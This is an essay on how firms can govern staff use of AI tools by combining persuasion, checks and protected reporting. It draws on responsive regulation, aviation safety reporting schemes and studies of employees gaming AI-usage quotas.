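The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out responsive regulation in 1992 to guide agencies dealing with companies that break rules. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. An inspector starts at the base, with conversation and appeals to social responsibility, and moves up to coercion only when gentler steps fail. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, adds that officials should come back down once the other side cooperates.

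In a firm, an employee who used an unapproved chatbot would first get an explanation and a better tool. Repeated use would lead to a written warning, then loss of access, then dismissal.

Few people should ever face the most severe sanctions, but they need to know those sanctions exist. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that an agency's visible capacity to escalate motivates people to solve problems cooperatively at the lowest level of enforcement. He also wants a third party involved, because an agency and a business dealing only with each other may reach a corrupt agreement. In a firm, a union or works council could be that third party. Braithwaite (2018) concedes that the evidence for deterrence is weak, but still includes it, partly because it motivates people to take up methods that work better.

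The best evidence for combining measures comes from research on corporate crime. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies in *What Works?*. Combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Among measures studied individually, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and its results varied with the type of study. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend consistent inspections together with education or cooperation.

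Their result supports combining methods, but not necessarily in the pyramid's order, since "a mixture" covers many arrangements. Companies facing an agency also differ from employees facing a boss.

More basically, escalation requires the enforcer to see when persuasion has failed. A firm that scans its laptops will notice if someone reinstalls a forbidden program after a friendly talk. If the employee switches to a phone instead, the firm will think the talk worked.

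### Protecting people who report

Aviation authorities have the same difficulty, because most near misses are known only to the people involved. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore started a confidential reporting program in 1975 and arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA removes the names and returns a stamped slip to the sender as proof of filing. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency does not seek these reports or use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* gives the total so far as over two million reports.

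The FAA still pursues violations that it learns about in other ways. It may record a violation against someone who filed a report, but it waives the fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

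Without these conditions, a pilot could break rules on purpose and file a report each time.

Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that requires aviation staff to report. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that they can be fined for failing to do so. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from punishment unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. A pilot's report does not incriminate a controller who reports the same event, so the controller has a reason to file before anyone asks. Breaching the promised confidentiality is an offense.

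Flight reports rose by more than 75% in the first two years of Denmark's new reporting law, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). But a freedom of information law had forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports in 1997, and by 1998 the number had fallen to half the 1996 level (Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark, 2007). If reports were still that low just before the new law, a 75% rise brought them to only about 88% of the 1996 figure. The new law also made reporting compulsory, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from immunity.

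Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident at Schiphol airport. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Reporting still fell by half, according to Moxon in FlightGlobal. The Danish and Dutch cases are stronger evidence that exposing people discourages reporting than that protecting them encourages it.

A firm that copies this system needs checks as well as protection for employees who report mistakes. Suppose an employee has uploaded a client's file by mistake. Admitting it would cost the employee $150 in embarrassment and another $1,000 in discipline. Staying silent carries a 10% chance of a $2,000 penalty, an average cost of $200, so the employee does better to stay silent. If the firm waives the discipline, admitting costs only $150 and the employee does better to report. But if the firm then halves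 its checks, the chance of discovery falls to 5%, the average cost of silence falls to $100, and silence is again the better choice.

### Five uses in one firm

The right mixture of norms and checks for AI depends on how visible a use is, how much harm it does if it stays hidden, and how much the firm relies on people to disclose it. The table applies these questions to an accounting firm.

| Use | Visible to the firm? | Harm if it stays hidden | Dependence on being told |
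|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting client data into a personal chatbot | Partly on laptops, hardly at all on phones | Severe, often permanent | High |
| Drafting internal email | Hardly | Slight | Almost none |
| Sending unreviewed AI text to a client | Errors are visible, their origin usually isn't | Serious, but avoidable before sending | Low |
| Installing an AI agent with file access | Mostly, on company laptops | Severe, and may grow while the agent runs | Moderate |
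| Using AI in a certification test | Only under supervision | Serious if clients rely on the certificate | High without supervision |

The firm should forbid staff from uploading client data to unapproved chatbots and supply a good approved one. On laptops, software should block even the first upload, because talking to the employee afterward won't retrieve the file. Anyone who reports an accidental upload within three days should face no penalty, but hiding one should be a separate and more serious offense. On phones, the firm has little to rely on except training, limited access to files and the promise of no penalty for prompt reporting.

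Staff should be free to draft internal email with the approved tool, without declaring it. Checking these emails would take more effort than the harm it prevented would justify. Everybody would ignore a disclosure rule, and that habit would lead staff to ignore the others. The ban on putting client data into personal chatbots still applies.

The firm should set rules for how staff review documents sent to clients, but not for how they draft them. Whoever sends a document confirms that they have checked its figures and sources, and a colleague re-checks one document in twenty at random. If someone sends 40 unreviewed documents a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be re-checked. If re-checking reveals the problem only half the time, the chance of discovery is 64%. The penalty is for a false confirmation, so staff can say they used a chatbot without risk.

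Staff should get approval before installing an AI agent, and approved agents should be able to open only the folders they need. Scans of company laptops can find many unapproved agents. Responsive regulation fits this case best because a repeat violation is usually visible. The firm can ask about the first unapproved agent and help the employee apply for approval, then take away installation rights if another appears. It should also keep the agent's activity records, since the employee may not know which files it opened.

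If a certification test measures what people know unaided, the firm should ban AI and supervise the test in person. Promising leniency to people who admit using AI will do little, because they would still lose the certificate. If staff will use AI on the job, the firm can allow it in the test and set harder questions.

Norms are enough to govern AI use in email, while tests rely almost entirely on supervision. Client data needs software, penalties and protected reporting together.

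### What employers have tried

Few companies publish the AI rules they give their own staff. *IGGA* (2025), a dataset of industry guidelines on generative AI, cites documents such as Google's AI principles, but staff can learn little from such broad public commitments about what they may paste into a chatbot. The questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use at work, better reflects typical rules. Its options include requiring training first, allowing only documents up to a certain level of confidentiality, and making staff anonymize what they enter. Of the participants the study analyzed, 121 worked for organizations without a policy and 103 for organizations with one.

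Amazon is an exception among AI developers. According to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026), its October 2026 guidance warns software engineers against treating the amount of AI they use as a measure of performance. The guidance describes discovering that current tools don't benefit one's work as "a finding, not a failing". This is a useful form of norm-based governance because it lets people be honest about AI's limits.

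Many employers began with bans. Samsung lifted one ban, then imposed another after it discovered the uploads, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023). JPMorgan also restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and launched its own interface more than a year later, in August 2024, according to IBM's *Four ways your organization can lower the security risk from shadow AI*. Neither company seems to have published figures on what its staff did in the meantime.

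The small interview study *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) covered blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Five of the eight admitted using it anyway, three of them on personal laptops. They feared being slower than their colleagues without it, so they may have had more reason than most to break the ban. One participant with some supervisory duties had "turned a blind eye" to others' use.

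The figures on approved tools are more encouraging. Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' cloud traffic, found that the share of workplace AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to well over half. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) dates the data to between October 2024 and October 2025. Some personal use may have moved to phones, which Netskope would not see, but the rise in managed accounts suggests that many people did switch. Because the customers did not introduce approved tools at random, the figures can't show how much of the change the tools caused.

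Having an approved tool is not enough if it doesn't meet employees' needs. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a survey in which 52% of employees had an approved tool, but only 33% said theirs fully met their needs. Of those who used unapproved AI, 57% said their direct managers knew and supported it, so any escalation in these firms would have to begin with the managers.

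Some advisers now recommend an amnesty for unapproved AI tools. Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty* argues for 30 days in which staff can reveal the tools they use without blame, so that the company can decide which to approve. The idea resembles aviation safety reporting. No company seems to have published how many people came forward or whether unapproved use fell afterward.

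Executives seem more inclined to start with punishment. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in which 78% of executives wanted to discipline unapproved AI use. Only 21% of workers recalled any warning about AI policy, and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved. The survey came from WalkMe, which sells software to help staff adopt new technology, so it has an interest in finding confusion. Even so, disciplining people who have never heard the rule skips the base of the pyramid.

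### When staff inflate their AI use

Other employers have checked whether staff use AI enough. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *Tokenmaxxing spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees also created an internal leaderboard, KiroRank, that ranked people by how many tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes) they used. Some ran AI agents on pointless tasks to raise their rank, and Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May 2026. At Meta, an employee's leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days before it was also taken down, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping staff use of AI to control costs.

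*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gaming at a large medical device company in China. The company had built an AI assistant for about 5,000 employees, but after a month only 14.8% had tried it. The company then required everyone to make 200 queries a month, and gave a formal warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2% of monthly pay for repeated ones. By the end of June 2025, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once.

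Much of that use was for show. Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries surged as the monthly deadline approached. Because the company kept the text of every query, the researchers could see that 31% were repeats or were unrelated to work.

The company lowered the target to 100 in July 2025, but its branches told their staff at different times and some never did. This let the researchers compare branches that had switched with those that had not. The lower target cut queries by about 29 per person a month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries did not change significantly. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, though the sales data came from only eight branches.

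The study compares a high target with a lower one, so it can't show that having no target would be better, and the original target did get many people to try the tool. But it shows that when a firm attaches a penalty to something easy to count, the logs reflect fear of the fine as well as use of the assistant. Managers who rely on those logs will overestimate how much AI helps.

### Will the protections hold?

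A combined system depends on promises to staff that some information will not be used against them. Aviation is good evidence that protected reporting can coexist with penalties, provided the people who receive the reports don't impose the punishments. A firm could have an outside lawyer or ombudsman receive reports, as NASA does in aviation. It could still meet a legal duty to disclose a leak by reporting the upload without naming the employee. Denmark's parliament exempted aviation reports from disclosure, but a firm cannot exempt its records from a court order, so it should promise only the protections it controls.

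Formal protection also doesn't guarantee trust. In 2007 the FAA called its safety culture very strong, while a representative of the air traffic controllers' union said the agency's air traffic organization "actually practices a blame and punishment culture" (Paylor, 2007).

Keeping security logs out of performance reviews looks harder. Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect their reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times that "managers are looking at it". Another admitted gaming the company's AI leaderboard after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. These are anonymous accounts from one company about token counts, not security logs. Still, it is nearly impossible to verify that managers are ignoring a record they can open.

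Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems about the records their organizations keep. Only 18 considered possible re-use of the data a concern, and 23 had seen employees resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

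A firm can make its promise more credible by restricting access to the logs, deleting them early, and letting staff representatives inspect the record of who has opened them. The representatives would act as Braithwaite's third party. These measures seem sensible, but nobody has tested whether they change how staff behave.

Weak evidence suggests that checks on approved tools push people toward personal devices. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* summarizes a TrustedTech survey in which 65% of senior decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31% of other employees. The decision-makers were also more likely to think that their employer monitored AI use. Some may have avoided approved tools to escape tracking, but senior people also have more freedom to ignore the rules. Netskope's figures are some evidence against the effect, since use of managed accounts grew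 even though employers could monitor them.

Heavy monitoring of an approved tool is a poor use of effort. The firm chose that tool because client data is reasonably safe in it, so detailed logs mostly record activity where the data is safest, and they make riskier alternatives more attractive to employees.

### Objections from both sides

Defenders of norms object that persuasion isn't really persuasion when everyone knows punishment comes next. An employee may agree with someone who can dismiss them and still not be convinced. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* examines a related worry about how the public reacts to regulators who move from persuasion to punishment. Supporters of responsive regulation can reply that every employer already has the power to dismiss, so the choice is whether to explain the rule before using that power. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help a firm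 that threatens escalation over phone use it cannot see. The experiment with imaginary checks suggested that an empty threat can do more harm than making no threat.

Defenders of checking object that a gentle first response lets every employee commit one breach without penalty. In a firm of 1,000, that could mean 1,000 leaked files before anyone is disciplined. The objection is decisive against trying persuasion first where the harm is permanent and software can prevent it, which is why the accounting firm blocks uploads from the start. It is weaker against waiving the penalty for an honest mistake, because the threat of discipline does little to stop someone who doesn't realize they are breaking a rule.

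A reporting waiver may still tempt people to be careless. The FAA's five-year condition limits this, and a firm could allow each person one waiver a year.

Both sides can also object that "combine them" is too vague to be proved wrong. A firm could make it testable by introducing protected reporting in some offices a few months before others, as the Chinese company's branches happened to do with the lower target. If reports rise only in the offices with the new rule, and blocked uploads do not rise there too, the protection is probably working without making staff careless.
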